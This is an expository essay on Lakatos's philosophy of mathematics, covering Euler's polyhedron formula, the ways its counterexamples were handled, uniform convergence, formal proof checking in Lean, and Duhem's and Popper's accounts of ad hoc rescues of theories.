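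Beta stops listing exceptions and asks why there were any. People had guessed the formula from cubes, octahedra, pyramids and prisms. They were mostly thinking of convex solids, and the formula failed once other kinds appeared. He therefore claims, "modestly, but safely", only that all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula. In strategic withdrawal, as Lakatos calls this, the defender stops dealing with individual exceptions and restricts the claim to a smaller domain that he believes has none.

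Beta's diagnosis paraphrases an 1826 letter by the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel. Abel complained that mathematicians who studied functions were everywhere using "the miserable way of inferring from the special to the general". He thought this rarely led them into contradictions because they had mostly dealt with functions expressible as power series, which are endless sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. Other functions seldom came up, and when they did, the general theorems failed. Abel restricted the suspect theorems to power series.

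One of these theorems was Cauchy's. It stated that if we add up an endless series of continuous functions and the series converges, the sum is continuous too. Abel pointed out an exception, the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Each term is a smooth wave, but the sum rises steadily to nearly π/2 as x approaches π and then drops suddenly to about −π/2. The sum of a power series is always continuous inside the range where the series converges, so Abel's restriction to power series was safe. But it also excluded other series whose sums are continuous everywhere, such as the one we get by replacing the coefficients with 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

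Legendre also retreated too far. His proof of Euler's formula covered more than the convex polyhedra, though not everything he had defined as a polyhedron. Yet in a note in small print, he restricted the formula to convex polyhedra. Lakatos suspects that Legendre had come across exceptions and never mentioned them.

Even a carefully restricted claim requires agreement on what its words mean. In the classroom, Gamma answers Beta's new theorem with his cylinder, which is convex. Beta calls this a joke, and the Teacher sets the cylinder aside. Beta could have replied that a polyhedron has flat faces and a cylinder's side is curved, but then he would have been denying that the cylinder is a polyhedron, as Delta did.

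The Teacher then warns Beta that the new domain may still contain exceptions, and that he may also have restricted the theorem too much, as Legendre did. For example, an L-shaped block has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, so V − E + F = 2, but Beta's theorem no longer covers it because it is not convex.

The Teacher also complains that Beta chose convexity without looking at the proof. He asks whether the proof, which did not prove the original conjecture, proves the improved one. Beta has no ready answer, and Eta remarks that monster-barrers never have this embarrassment. Beta then argues that every convex polyhedron will stretch flat after losing a face, although some other polyhedra will not. He adds that the other lemmas are obviously true of convex polyhedra too, so the proof is now rigorous. The Teacher replies that the lemmas looked obviously true before, and will look so again until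 someone discovers the next exception.

Beta asks the Teacher for a counterexample, but none exists, since all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula. But the Teacher is right that Beta had not established this. Beta relied on the lemma about removing the triangles in a suitable order, which was still unproved. He also used the proof only to check a restriction he had chosen on other grounds. If he had asked which solids can be stretched flat, he could have kept the L-shaped block.

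### Choosing what to exclude

Exception-barring sometimes produces exactly the right restriction. Suppose someone claims that every positive integer has an even number of divisors. This is true of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8; the divisors of 6, for example, are 1, 2, 3 and 6. But 1 has only one divisor, 4 and 9 have three each, and 16 has five. A defender who accepts these as counterexamples still has to decide which numbers to exclude.

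| Excluded numbers | Is the remaining claim true? | Excluded unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 and 16 | No, 25 has three divisors | None |
| Numbers ending in 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9 | No, 100 has nine divisors | 5, 6, 11, 14 and many others |
| All numbers except primes | Yes | 6, 8, 10 and many others |
| Squares | Yes | None |
| Numbers with an odd number of divisors | Yes, by definition | None |

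Listing the four known counterexamples protects the claim only up to 24. The rule about last digits excludes every square up to 81 but fails at 100, and it also needlessly excludes many numbers that have an even number of divisors. Restricting the claim to primes is completely safe because a prime has exactly two divisors, but for the same reason the restricted claim is almost uninformative. The last row is this claim's equivalent of Definition P.

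Excluding the squares gives a true theorem, as we can see by pairing divisors that multiply to give the number. The divisors of 12 are 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4. The divisors of 16 are 1 and 16, 2 and 8, and 4, which has no partner because 4 × 4 = 16. A divisor lacks a partner only if the number is that divisor times itself, so every square has an odd number of divisors and every other positive integer has an even number. The restriction therefore excludes only counterexamples, and the same argument gives the defender a second theorem, about the squares.

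Colton and Pease automated this kind of search in *The TM system for repairing non-theorems*. Their system starts with a false mathematical claim and combines three programs. Mace generates examples that support the claim and examples that contradict it. HR, a machine learning program, then invents concepts that sort the examples. The system can exclude a concept that fits the counterexamples, as in piecemeal exclusion, or withdraw to one that fits only supporting examples. With the numbers from 1 to 10, "square" would fit all the counterexamples and none of the other numbers, while "prime" would fit 2, 3, 5 and 7, all of which support the claim. The system uses Otter, a theorem prover, to turn the false claim into related results that it can prove.

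This addresses the Teacher's worry about undiscovered exceptions, because a claim that Otter has proved has none. His worry about retreating too far remains, because a prover would prove the theorem about primes as readily as the one about non-squares. Someone still has to compare how much each theorem covers. The proof also does not help suggest the concept.

*Trial and error mathematics* (2018) describes another computer version of Lakatos's ideas, in which mathematical argument is a game between players. Piecemeal exclusion is one of the moves, along with raising a counterexample and barring a monster. The players can exchange roles, so a player who has been defending a claim can later attack one. The game is closer to Lakatos's classroom than Colton and Pease's system is, in that the counterexamples come from an opponent and can arrive after a player has restricted the claim.

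The divisor claim is unusually easy to repair. Anyone can check the positive integers in order, so the counterexamples we find do not depend on what we happen to imagine. Nobody can go through the polyhedra like this, and Lhuilier learned of one exception from a friend's crystals. Mathematicians also already had the concept of a square. Without it, a defender could only keep adding numbers to a list of exceptions. Even with it, someone who had seen only 1, 4 and 9 might have excluded just 1 and the squares of primes, and 16 would have been another counterexample.

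### Counterexamples in online mathematics

Lakatos worked mainly from publications, which usually leave out the false starts. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied online conversations that still show them. Many of these conversations came from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. In Martin and Pease's sample, 36% of the questions asked whether a statement was true, or under what circumstances. Some 34% of the responses gave explicit examples, either as evidence for a conjecture or as counterexamples to it. In 37% of the discussions somebody noticed an error and corrected it, not counting cases where a response simply refuted the conjecture in the question.

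Hardly anyone defended a mistake as stubbornly as Delta. Martin and Pease saw little serious disagreement, which they attributed partly to the site's rules and partly to the participants' shared knowledge.

They also studied a group of 27 people who solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad together on a blog. It took them 74 minutes and 174 comments. A third of the comments dealt mainly with examples and counterexamples, 20% with conjectures and only 14% with proof strategies. The problem was about a "windmill", a line that turns around one of a set of points until it meets another, which then becomes the new pivot. The participants had to show that, with the right start, the line would use every point as a pivot infinitely often.

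Several participants thought at first that the line extended in only one direction from its pivot, like the sail of a windmill. They then found what looked like a counterexample, an equilateral triangle with a fourth point in the middle. A half-line ends up going round the three corners and never returns to the middle. The right response was to correct the misreading. Restricting the claim to exclude this arrangement would have weakened a true theorem for nothing, so exception-barring is justified only when the counterexample is genuine.

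The percentages measure how much mathematicians rely on examples, not how often anyone used a particular method of Lakatos's. Martin and Pease say that with enough ingenuity one could fit most of their examples into at least one of his categories, and that the choice often depends on context. They illustrate this with an exchange about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Someone had asked whether certain chains of subgroups exist, and the mathematician Derek Holt showed how to build arbitrarily long ones from an odd prime number q. Another user asked why q had to be odd.

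Holt replied less than two hours later that q need not be odd. Given the whole conversation, Martin and Pease read this reply as monster-adjustment. They add that the reply alone could be a variation on exception-barring, in which someone strengthens a claim by removing an unnecessary condition. Beta never tries this after he retreats to convex polyhedra, and Legendre did not try it either.

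## Using the counterexample to find the faulty step in the proof

The Teacher also restricts the claim, but he takes the restriction from the proof. When a solid contradicts the claim, he looks for a step of the proof that fails for it, writes down what that step assumes, and makes this assumption, or lemma, a condition of the claim. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation. The lemma stays as it was, and the new claim covers only the cases for which the lemma is true.

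The picture frame fails the first step of the proof, the flattening lemma, because we cannot stretch a rubber frame flat after cutting out one face. Alpha explains that the solids that satisfy the lemma are those that can be inflated into a ball. If we can inflate a rubber solid into a ball, we can cut out one face and spread the rest on a table. Conversely, if the rest lies flat, we can bend it up into a round vase and put the missing face back as a lid, which gives us a ball. A frame inflates into a torus, the shape of a swimming ring. The Teacher calls polyhedra "simple" if they can be stretched flat after losing a face, and restates the claim as V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron.

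This condition also excludes the nested cubes, both pairs of tetrahedra and the urchin, although the Teacher was considering only the frame. It keeps the L-shaped block, which Beta excluded when he restricted the claim to convex polyhedra, because a rubber L inflates into a ball as easily as a cube does.

### The crested cube

Alpha says he will show that he understands the method by refuting its result. He puts a small cube on the middle of a larger one. This "crested cube" has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It is simple because it can be inflated into a ball, so the new claim is false. It also shows that Beta's earlier list of exceptions is incomplete, because it has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure.

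The Teacher replies that Alpha has refuted the improved conjecture but not the method of improving it, and he goes back to the proof. After we remove an ordinary face and flatten the rest, the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but the proof needs 1. Next we draw diagonals. The top of the large cube is a square ring around the base of the small one. A diagonal from an outer corner of this ring to an inner one leaves the ring in one piece, so it adds an edge but no face, and the sum drops to 1. After that, every diagonal adds one edge and one face, as the triangulation lemma requires. So the lemma fails for exactly one diagonal, which accounts for the difference between 3 and 2.

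Beta thinks the new condition should be that all faces are triangles, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The Teacher points out that the proof needs only that every diagonal cuts its face in two. He calls a face with this property "simply connected", which for flat faces with corners means that the face has no hole. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. Beta's slip shows why the lemma must be worded exactly, since a careless version can exclude most of the solids that the proof covers.

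Lhuilier had noticed the crested cube in 1812–13, but for decades people treated such solids as curiosities. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen recalled a similar one from his college notebook, with the remark that "oddly enough" V − E + F is 3. "And that ended the matter," he wrote. Hugo Steinhaus still overlooked ring-shaped faces in 1960, when he wrote that if we divide a globe into countries, V + F = E + 2 whatever the political situation. Lakatos objects that San Marino lies entirely inside Italy, which makes Italy a ring-shaped face.

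Delta, now a convert, wants to make the removal lemma a third condition. Alpha asks where this would stop, since the proof also assumes that every triangle has three vertices. The class agrees to leave out lemmas that are trivially true or that follow from conditions already in the theorem. Epsilon says the removal lemma follows from the condition that the polyhedron is simple. Alpha then declares the theorem perfect.

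### The cylinder and its hidden lemma

Gamma then brings back the cylinder, which has no vertices and a sum of 1 but seems to meet both conditions. Alpha protests that the cylinder was only a joke and that no serious mathematician would take it for a polyhedron. Gamma asks why he did not protest against the urchin, which was almost as strange. Alpha was still attacking the conjecture when the urchin came up, and he is now defending a theorem.

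Alpha next tries to show that the cylinder violates one of the stated lemmas. Removing its curved side leaves the top and bottom disconnected. But the flattening lemma requires only that we can stretch the solid flat after removing some face, and we can do this with the cylinder by removing the bottom. Alpha then objects that nobody can draw a diagonal on a cylinder, because a diagonal joins two vertices and a cylinder has none. Gamma answers that a face is simply connected if every diagonal cuts it in two, and that this is true of a face without diagonals, just as it is true that every unicorn in this room is white. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

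Alpha says that the lemma always contained an unstated clause requiring at least one diagonal. Taken literally, this clause would exclude the tetrahedron, because a triangle has no diagonals either. Theta reminds him that he once ridiculed Delta for producing a hidden clause after every counterexample. Gamma adds that before the cylinder turned up, Alpha could not have imagined that the assumption might be false, so he can hardly claim to have had it in mind.

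Gamma accepts that the proof contains a hidden lemma. He only wants Alpha to admit that the theorem was false without it. To find the lemma, we can try to carry out the proof on the cylinder. Removing the bottom and flattening the rest gives a disc with a ring around it. The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, but there are no corners to draw them from. The hidden lemma is therefore that edges end in vertices, and Gamma adds this as a third condition. If we put a vertex on each circle and join the two by a straight edge down the side, the cylinder has 2 vertices, 3 edges and 3 faces, and satisfies the formula.

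Adding almost any statement that is false of the cylinder as a condition would have protected the theorem equally well. Lambda, another pupil, suggests "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges". The cylinder contradicts this, so the condition would exclude it, along with the cube, which has 12 edges. But no step of the proof uses this condition. Lambda concludes that the new lemma has to come from the proof, because otherwise lemma-incorporation would be no better than Beta's list of exceptions.

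Historically, the hidden lemma was the flattening lemma. J. C. Becker pointed out in 1869 that Cauchy had silently assumed that all polyhedra are simple, and called this an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that Cauchy must have noticed the theorem's exceptions and meant it only for convex polyhedra. Lakatos checked Cauchy's 1812 text, which is good evidence against Steinitz. Its heading mentions convex polyhedra, but Cauchy stresses that Euler's theorem holds for any polyhedron, and he explicitly restricts three neighbouring results to convex ones.

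### The method of proofs and refutations

Lakatos's pupils turn these moves into five rules.

1. Try to prove the conjecture and also to refute it. List the lemmas that are not trivial, and look for counterexamples to them as well as to the conjecture.
2. If a case contradicts the conjecture, give the conjecture up. Find a suitable lemma that the case also contradicts, and make it a condition of a new conjecture. Do not dismiss the case as a monster, and state every hidden lemma.
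3. If a case contradicts a lemma, check whether it contradicts the conjecture too.
4. If it contradicts only the lemma, try to replace the lemma with one that it does not contradict.
5. Whatever the case contradicts, look for a deeper theorem to which it is no longer a counterexample.

The third rule explains how Alpha found the picture frame. He doubted the flattening lemma and looked for a solid that would not stretch flat. So a proof can help critics find counterexamples as well as help defenders deal with them. The fourth rule describes what the Teacher did when Gamma removed a triangle from the middle of the cube's network.

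Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, notes that nobody can apply such rules mechanically and that they do not always lead to true or interesting results. For instance, the second rule requires a "suitable" lemma, and Lambda's 17 edges show how bad the choice of lemma can be.

### What the restricted theorem leaves out

The pupil Omega complains that every new condition makes the theorem more certain but also reduces what it covers. He asks the class to consider a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it. This solid has 16 vertices, 8 from the cube and 8 from the hole. It has 24 edges, with 12 on the outside of the cube, 8 around the two openings and 4 along the hole. Its 10 faces are 4 ordinary outer sides, 2 outer sides with a hole in the middle and 4 sides inside the hole. Since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, the drilled cube satisfies Euler's formula. But the theorem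 excludes it, both because it has a tunnel and because two of its faces are ring-shaped.

Beta finds this irrational. A solid with a tunnel breaks the formula, and so does one with a ring-shaped face, yet the drilled cube has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces and satisfies it. The theorem is true but does not explain why the formula holds for this cube.

A different proof might cover more solids. Legendre projected the faces from a point inside the polyhedron onto a surrounding sphere. This works for the L-shaped block, because every face is visible from a point in its corner. It fails for a U-shaped block, because the inner sides of both arms are not visible from any single point inside the block. Gergonne imagined looking in through one transparent face, or, in Omega's version, taking a photograph through it. His proof covers every polyhedron whose whole interior is visible in this way.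 Cauchy's proof also covers the U-shaped block, because the block can be inflated into a ball.

Lakatos's contemporaries and predecessors usually spoke of different proofs of Euler's theorem. Beta realises that this is misleading, because each proof supports a different theorem, with its own conditions. Gergonne seems to have been the first to appreciate that Cauchy's proof was deeper than the other proofs. He praised it for not assuming convexity, but did not ask what it did assume.

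### A formula for solids with tunnels

Zeta, another pupil, thinks the class has been too attached to the number 2. The original problem was to find how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron. People concentrated on 2 because they happened to begin with solids for which V − E + F = 2. Zeta builds the other solids out of pieces he already understands instead of excluding them.

Suppose we take two solids that satisfy Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, and glue them together along a matching face. Their values of V − E + F add up to 4. The two glued faces disappear. Each pair of matching vertices or edges merges into one, but these losses cancel because a polygon has as many edges as vertices. The value for the new solid is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

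If we glue the solids together at two separate places, four faces disappear and the sum is 0. Two U-shaped blocks show how this works. Each has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. Glued together at the ends of their arms, they form a frame with 24 vertices, 40 edges and 16 faces, and 24 − 40 + 16 = 0. If we then glue both ends of a third U to the frame like a handle, we add 2 for the new block and lose 4 faces, so the sum falls to −2. Every further tunnel lowers it by 2. For a closed surface in one piece, with g tunnels and simply connected faces,

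V − E + F = 2 − 2g.

Rho reaches the same formula by cutting. Slicing the mitred picture frame open along one of its corners duplicates 4 vertices and 4 edges and adds 2 faces, so the sum (vertices − edges + faces) rises by 2. The frame is now a bent bar, which can be inflated into a ball and so must have a sum of 2. The sum for the uncut frame was therefore 0.

The formula needs a small correction when faces have holes. We can turn a ring-shaped face into an ordinary one by drawing an edge from the rim to the hole. The formula holds for the solid with that edge added, and removing the edge raises V − E + F by 1. So with h holes in the faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g + h.

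| Solid | Tunnels (g) | Holes in faces (h) | 2 − 2g + h | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 |
| Crested cube | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |
| Mitred picture frame | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Drilled cube | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 |

The drilled cube satisfies Euler's formula because its tunnel lowers V − E + F by 2 and its two ring-shaped faces together raise it by 2. A solid with cavities has several surfaces, and its total is the sum of their values. That total is 2 + 2 = 4 for the nested cubes and 0 + 2 = 2 for the frame with a hollow in its wood, which Beta excluded although it satisfied his claim.

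Lhuilier arrived at roughly this formula in 1812–13 by studying his exceptions, but he could not prove the part about tunnels. It also isn't always clear how many tunnels a solid has. A tunnel that branches inside a block and comes out in three places could count as one, two or three. In 1879 R. Hoppe used a definition taken from the proof, counting the cuts that one can make while leaving the polyhedron in one piece. By that count, the branching tunnel counts as two.

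Gamma would have stopped before the corrections for holes and cavities, which he thinks are trivial. Becker's experience supports him. After years of work, Becker published a general formula in 1869 and announced that it settled the subject. Then he learned that Lhuilier had known all this more than fifty years earlier. He quickly combined the formula with one by Camille Jordan, and had to add that Johann Listing had gone further.

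Kepler's great stellated dodecahedron has 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so it satisfies Euler's formula (20 − 30 + 12 = 2), but Cauchy's proof does not apply to it. Poincaré later found a proof using vector algebra that does. According to Currie, Poincaré's proof also explains the cylinder, but does not cover polyhedra that are not simply connected.

### Concepts that come from proofs

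By this stage, the class is discussing more than what Euler called polyhedra. The pupil Pi points out that a globe showing a political map satisfies the theorem, as long as no country surrounds another country or a sea. The globe has no flat faces or straight edges, but Cauchy's argument never needed them. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could be bent, and around 1861 Arthur Cayley and Listing saw that the edges could be curved too. The condition "simple" therefore excludes picture frames but includes many objects that nobody would have called polyhedra before.

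Lakatos calls such concepts proof-generated but, as Werndl observes, never says exactly what the term means. She takes him to mean that people need the definition to prove a particular conjecture they value. It isn't enough that a proof uses the concept, because mathematicians use all their definitions in proofs sooner or later.

On this account, the same definition can be monster-barring at one time and proof-generated at another. Delta's definition of a polyhedron as a surface became proof-generated when mathematicians adopted it for Cauchy's argument and the theory that grew out of it. They then no longer needed the concept of a cavity, since a solid with a cavity has two surfaces.

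### Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions

Lakatos found the same pattern in the history of Cauchy's theorem that a convergent sum of continuous functions is continuous. Abel's series contradicted the theorem, and Abel responded by restricting it to power series rather than looking for the faulty step in the proof.

In the usual argument, s(x) is the complete sum at the point x, sₙ(x) is the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) is the remainder, so s(x) = sₙ(x) + rₙ(x). We have to show that s changes very little when we move a very short distance from x to x + h. The function sₙ is a sum of finitely many continuous functions, so it changes very little if h is small enough. The remainder is tiny at both points if n is large enough, because the series converges. So s also changes very little.

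The gap in the proof is the phrase "large enough". Convergence guarantees that the remainder eventually becomes small at each point, but some points may need far more terms than others. We have to choose n before we know how small h must be, and the remainder at x + h may still be large for that n. If we add more terms to reduce it, we may need a smaller h, and the remainder at the new x + h may again be large.

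Every term of Abel's series is 0 at x = π, so the partial sum sₙ(π) is 0 for every n. Since sₙ is continuous, it is also close to 0 just below π, but the complete sum is close to π/2 there. However many terms we add, the remainder is still about π/2 at some point just below π.

In 1847 Philipp Ludwig von Seidel examined the proof and found the missing condition, which mathematicians now call uniform convergence. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a single number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for every n ≥ N and every x in the interval. With this condition the argument is valid, and the sum is continuous. Lakatos thinks Seidel was also the first to state the second rule, that after finding a counterexample we should return to the proof to look for a lemma to add.

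Seidel's condition covers more than Abel's. The earlier sine series with coefficients 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on is not a power series, but its sum is continuous everywhere. A sine is always between −1 and 1, so the remainder after n terms is at most 1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … for every x. The series therefore converges uniformly.

But requiring uniform convergence also excludes some series whose sums are continuous. Suppose sₙ is 0 everywhere except for a smooth hump of height 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/n. As n grows, the hump gets narrower and moves towards 0. At any given point sₙ is eventually 0, so the complete sum is 0 everywhere and therefore continuous. Yet for every n the remainder has size 1 at some point, so the convergence is not uniform. Seidel's theorem does not cover this series, much as the restricted theorem about polyhedra does not cover the drilled cube.

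It is less clear that Cauchy made a mistake. In *Proofs and Refutations* Lakatos credits him with teaching mathematicians to state the domain in which a proof is valid. But Currie finds no evidence in the book that Cauchy treated the exceptions to his own theorem this way. Lakatos even suggests that Cauchy did his best to ignore them.

Lakatos changed his mind in a later essay, "Cauchy and the Continuum", where he argued that Cauchy was using an older theory of the number line, which goes back to Leibniz and allows infinitely small distances. Such a line has points infinitely close to π. A series that converges everywhere would have to converge at those points too, and Abel's does not. On this reading, the theorem was true and Abel's series was not a counterexample. Seidel would then have reinterpreted the theorem within a different theory rather than corrected it.

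This is a claim about what Cauchy had always meant, so it needs the same kind of evidence as Delta's claim about polyhedra. If Lakatos's later view is right, one of his two main examples does not show a mathematician using a counterexample to find a mistake. The example still shows why the theorem needs another condition if x ranges over the ordinary real numbers, because that version of the argument has a gap whatever Cauchy meant.

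### Does criticism ever end?

Kappa believes that no theorem is safe, because critics can always stretch the meaning of a word. Gamma challenges him to refute the theorem with its three conditions. Kappa takes the two tetrahedra that share an edge, removes a face and says that he can stretch the rest flat if he opens the shared edge into two. Gamma objects that this is splitting, not stretching, since stretching must not turn one point into two. Kappa asks whether that is yet another definition. He is even prepared to refute 2 + 2 = 4, on the grounds that two two-pound articles delivered in a one-pound box make five pounds.

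John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited Lakatos's book, disagreed with this. As Currie reports it, they remarked that a proof remains valid however we stretch its descriptive terms. If the conditions of the theorem imply V − E + F = 2, they imply it whatever we mean by "face" or "stretch", provided that we use each word in the same sense throughout and don't change the meanings of logical words such as "all", "some", "not" and "and". If Kappa reinterprets "stretch" so that splitting an edge counts as stretching, the tetrahedra may satisfy the first condition, but another premise must now be false, namely that stretching leaves the number of edges unchanged.

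Currie accepts this point about validity, but he thinks Lakatos was mainly worried that the restricted theorem gives us too little information about solids that interest us. The drilled cube reveals this shortcoming without showing that the theorem is false, and more rigour will not fix it.

Currie also admits that we have to stop stretching concepts somewhere. If "polyhedron" could mean anything, someone could ask how many faces a continuous function has. He suggests that stretching a concept is worthwhile if it leads to interesting new conjectures, but concedes that this is hardly a satisfactory answer. This criterion does at least distinguish the picture frame, which led to the formula for tunnels, from Kappa's box.

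The editors' argument defends a proof against Kappa only if the premises imply the conclusion, and someone still has to show that they do. Alpha was sure that his two conditions implied the formula, but the cylinder turned out to be a counterexample.

### How widely the pattern applies

Lakatos drew most of his evidence from polyhedra and from nineteenth-century work on functions. Werndl notes that Lakatos never explicitly said how far he thought his ideas about definitions applied. Some of his remarks sound completely general, but Brendan Larvor points out that Lakatos denied in his thesis that his account fits all of mathematics. The Teacher makes a similar concession in the classroom, saying that in a mature theory a proof may simply establish the original conjecture without improving it.

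According to Werndl, Mary Leng objects that counterexamples may have driven older mathematics but do not drive the mathematics of the twentieth century. David Corfield thinks Lakatos did not mean his account to cover the established branches of twentieth-century mathematics. Werndl finds this implausible, because one of Lakatos's own examples is the definition of a measurable set that Constantin Carathéodory used in 1914. Measurable sets are those to which a theory of size applies. The definition looks strange at first sight, and Paul Halmos wrote that its greatest justification was its success in proving a particular theorem about extending measures. Halmos's remark supports Lakatos on proof-generated definitions, but it does not show that a counterexample prompted this one.

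Lakatos also claimed that mathematicians did not use the method of proofs and refutations before the 1840s. Currie asks how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it, and finds no answer in the book. He thinks Lakatos relied too much on showing that the rules agree with history, when he could have defended them on their merits. That defence is easier. If a case contradicts an argument's conclusion, then either a premise is false or the premises do not imply the conclusion, and it makes sense to find out which, even if few mathematicians ever worked this way.

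### Proofs that a computer has checked

Hidden lemmas go unnoticed because people who read a proof fill in the gaps without realizing it. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof for such gaps. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would have rejected the argument for Cauchy's theorem at the point where one n has to work for every nearby x. The user would then have had to prove that such an n exists or add a condition that guarantees it.

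Lakatos thought that no mathematician would be interested in such "dreary" mechanical checking. Currie replies that a problem does not become unimportant because a machine can solve it. He thinks one of modern logic's most philosophically important achievements was to show that the question whether something is a formal proof has a definite answer.

If a program has accepted a proof and someone then finds an apparent counterexample, the proof has no faulty step unless the program has a bug or its axioms contradict each other. Otherwise, either the case does not meet the conditions as the user wrote them, or the formal theorem does not mean what the user intended. Lakatos later proposed that a formal theory should faithfully translate some informal mathematics, and that an informal theorem can count against the translation if the two disagree. Currie adds that the informal theorem may be wrong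 instead, so a disagreement does not show whether to change it or the formal theory.

Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, is easy to mistranslate into Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) never goes below zero, so 8 − 12 is 0. If a user declares V, E and F to be natural numbers and types V − E + F, Lean works out V − E first. Every ordinary polyhedron has more edges than vertices, because at least three edges meet at each vertex and each edge has only two ends. Lean therefore always computes V − E as 0, so the formula means that the polyhedron has two faces. The cube, which has six, is a counterexample. The user can fix this by using integers, which can be negative, or by writing V + F = E + 2.

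In that case the user would soon notice that something was wrong, because the proof would fail. The mistake is worse if the same expression appears as a condition. For example, the drilled cube refutes the claim that every polyhedron with V − E + F = 2 inflates into a ball, since its sum is 2 and it inflates into a torus. But in the faulty translation the condition means "has two faces", and every polyhedron has at least four. The formal claim is therefore vacuously true, like Gamma's statement about the diagonals of a circle, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

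Testing the condition on a familiar case would reveal the mistake, though checking the proof again would not. The ordinary cube should satisfy the condition but does not.

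## What makes a rescue ad hoc

Anyone who doubts the flattening lemma can test it separately from the rest of Cauchy's proof by trying to stretch a solid flat. Scientists can rarely test an assumption on its own, because their predictions depend on both the theory and auxiliary hypotheses, for example about how their instruments work or what else might affect the result. If a prediction fails, they can blame one of these hypotheses instead of the theory.

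Rescuing a claim from a counterexample is sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where it should have been according to Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Other rescues sound more like excuses, and critics call them ad hoc. Votsis's *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* starts from the dictionary definition of the phrase, "formed, arranged, or done for a particular purpose only". Adams and Le Verrier also had a particular purpose, to explain the orbit of Uranus, so having one can't be what makes a rescue bad.

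### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), contrasted physics with physiology. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement can cut one and see whether the animal still moves. He doesn't need the theory to see this, whereas a physicist needs theories even to read an instrument.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener. F. E. Neumann had claimed that the vibrations in polarized light are parallel to the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam of light and its reflection should combine to form alternating dark and light bands. He found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations, and that a photographic plate records this brightness.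 Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's claim by measuring brightness by potential energy instead.

The prediction follows from the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses together, so when it fails, we can deduce only that at least one of them is false. Mathematicians in this position can check the lemmas one at a time. Duhem compares this to a watchmaker taking a broken watch apart and examining each wheel. He thinks a physicist is more like a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to work out the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

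Grünbaum argued in *The Duhemian Argument* that logic does not guarantee that changing the auxiliaries will always save a hypothesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, replied that Duhem never claimed such a guarantee, only that a failed prediction cannot conclusively refute one hypothesis by itself.

One kind of rescue always works. Suppose we used H to predict that a lamp would light, but it stayed dark. We can replace the auxiliaries with the statement "If H is true, the lamp stays dark", which together with H implies what we saw. This is the scientific equivalent of Definition P. It protects H from the counterexample, but we learn nothing about lamps from it, so we need a way to distinguish it from a rescue like Adams and Le Verrier's.

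### Popper's stratagems

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper tried to say what makes a rescue ad hoc. He was answering the conventionalists, who held that the laws of nature are conventions we choose, so that no observation can refute them. He listed four ways they could protect a theory, admitted that the list might be incomplete, and proposed a rule against each.

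| Conventionalist stratagem | Popper's rule |
|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary hypothesis | Accept it only if it makes the system more testable |
| Change a definition | Test the result as if it were a new system, and never change the meaning of a word secretly |
| Doubt the experimenter | Accept an experiment that others can check, or reject it because of counter-experiments |
| Doubt the theoretician, for example for not believing that someone will derive the right result later | Disregard mere promises of future derivations |

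Popper's example of changing a definition is close to monster-barring. The philosopher Hans Cornelius thought the melting point of lead was part of the meaning of "lead", so a similar substance with a different melting point would not be lead. Popper replied that we can identify the element by its atomic number, 82. The statement that this element always melts at a particular temperature could turn out to be false, whatever we call the element.

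Popper accepted that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is open to refutation. Scientists have to decide to treat it as refutable, by refusing to use the stratagems. But he did not want them to abandon a theory after every odd result. He required a reproducible effect for a refutation, and he allowed scientists to dismiss an unrepeatable measurement as an error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also recognised that scientists can keep a theory after failed predictions if there is no better rival theory.

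Popper held that a testable theory forbids certain things, so a good auxiliary hypothesis makes the system forbid more than it did before. His example was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids any two electrons in an atom from being in the same state.

It is often hard to say whether a modified system forbids more than the original. Suppose we change "Bread nourishes" to "All bread nourishes except bread from one region of France". Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, agrees with earlier critics of Popper that this change doesn't plausibly make the claim less testable. Whether it does depends on what "except" means. If the new claim leaves open whether bread from that region nourishes, it forbids less than the old one. If it implies that bread from that region does not nourish, it still covers all bread, and a single nourishing loaf from the region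 would refute it.

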